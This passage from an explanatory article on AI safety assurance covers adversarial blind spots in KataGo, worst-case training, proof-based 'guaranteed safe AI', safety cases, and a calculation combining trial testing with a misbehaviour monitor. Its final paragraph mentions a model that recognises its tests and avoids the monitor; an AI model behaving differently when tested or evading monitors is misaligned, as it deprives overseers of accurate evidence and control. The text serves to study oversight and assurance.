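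The Go results don't settle which differences matter more. KataGo played to win, as its developers intended, but misjudged the position. This shows that an extremely skilled system can have a blind spot, which is a failure of competence, not aims. The results make it unwise to assume that a system will behave well everywhere because it behaves well on average, but they can't show how often training produces wrong aims.

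### Worst-case training, proofs and safety cases

One response to these limits is to change the training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2019 essay that developers should train systems never to behave unacceptably on any input, not just to do well on average. An adversary looks for inputs that would cause unacceptable behaviour, and the system learns from them. The adversary may be unable to construct such an input, as in the extreme case where it would have to contain a valid digital signature, so Christiano also suggested a relaxed version in which describing the input is enough. The Go experiments show how hard the basic version is even in a game with fixed rules. Tseng and colleagues list the relaxed version among the ways to make attacks easier to find.

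Another response is to replace tests with proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. This would provide the verification that Goodfellow and Papernot called for, and it would cover consequences in the world instead of small changes to an input.

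Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate model or specification for a system that acts in the open world. A proof holds only for the world the model describes, and human reactions are much harder to describe than the movements of two aircraft. Nobody has a formula for recognising a cat, which gives some support to this doubt. For narrower tasks, the collision-avoidance proofs support the proposal.

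A third response is to keep the tests and add other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

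OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards that such an argument could use. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment at release. An argument of this kind is meant to show that the whole arrangement is safe enough even if the model isn't aligned, so it doesn't certify the model's alignment.

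Combining evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 30,000 clean trials show that a model misbehaves in at most one use in 10,000, and a monitor catches all of 300 examples of misbehaviour, which shows that it misses at most 1%. Uncaught misbehaviour then occurs in at most one use in a million, with at least 90% confidence. Reaching the same bound at that confidence by testing the model alone would take about two million clean trials. But the calculation assumes that the 300 examples resemble misbehaviour in real use. A model that could recognise its tests might also be able to avoid the monitor, in which case neither bound would hold.
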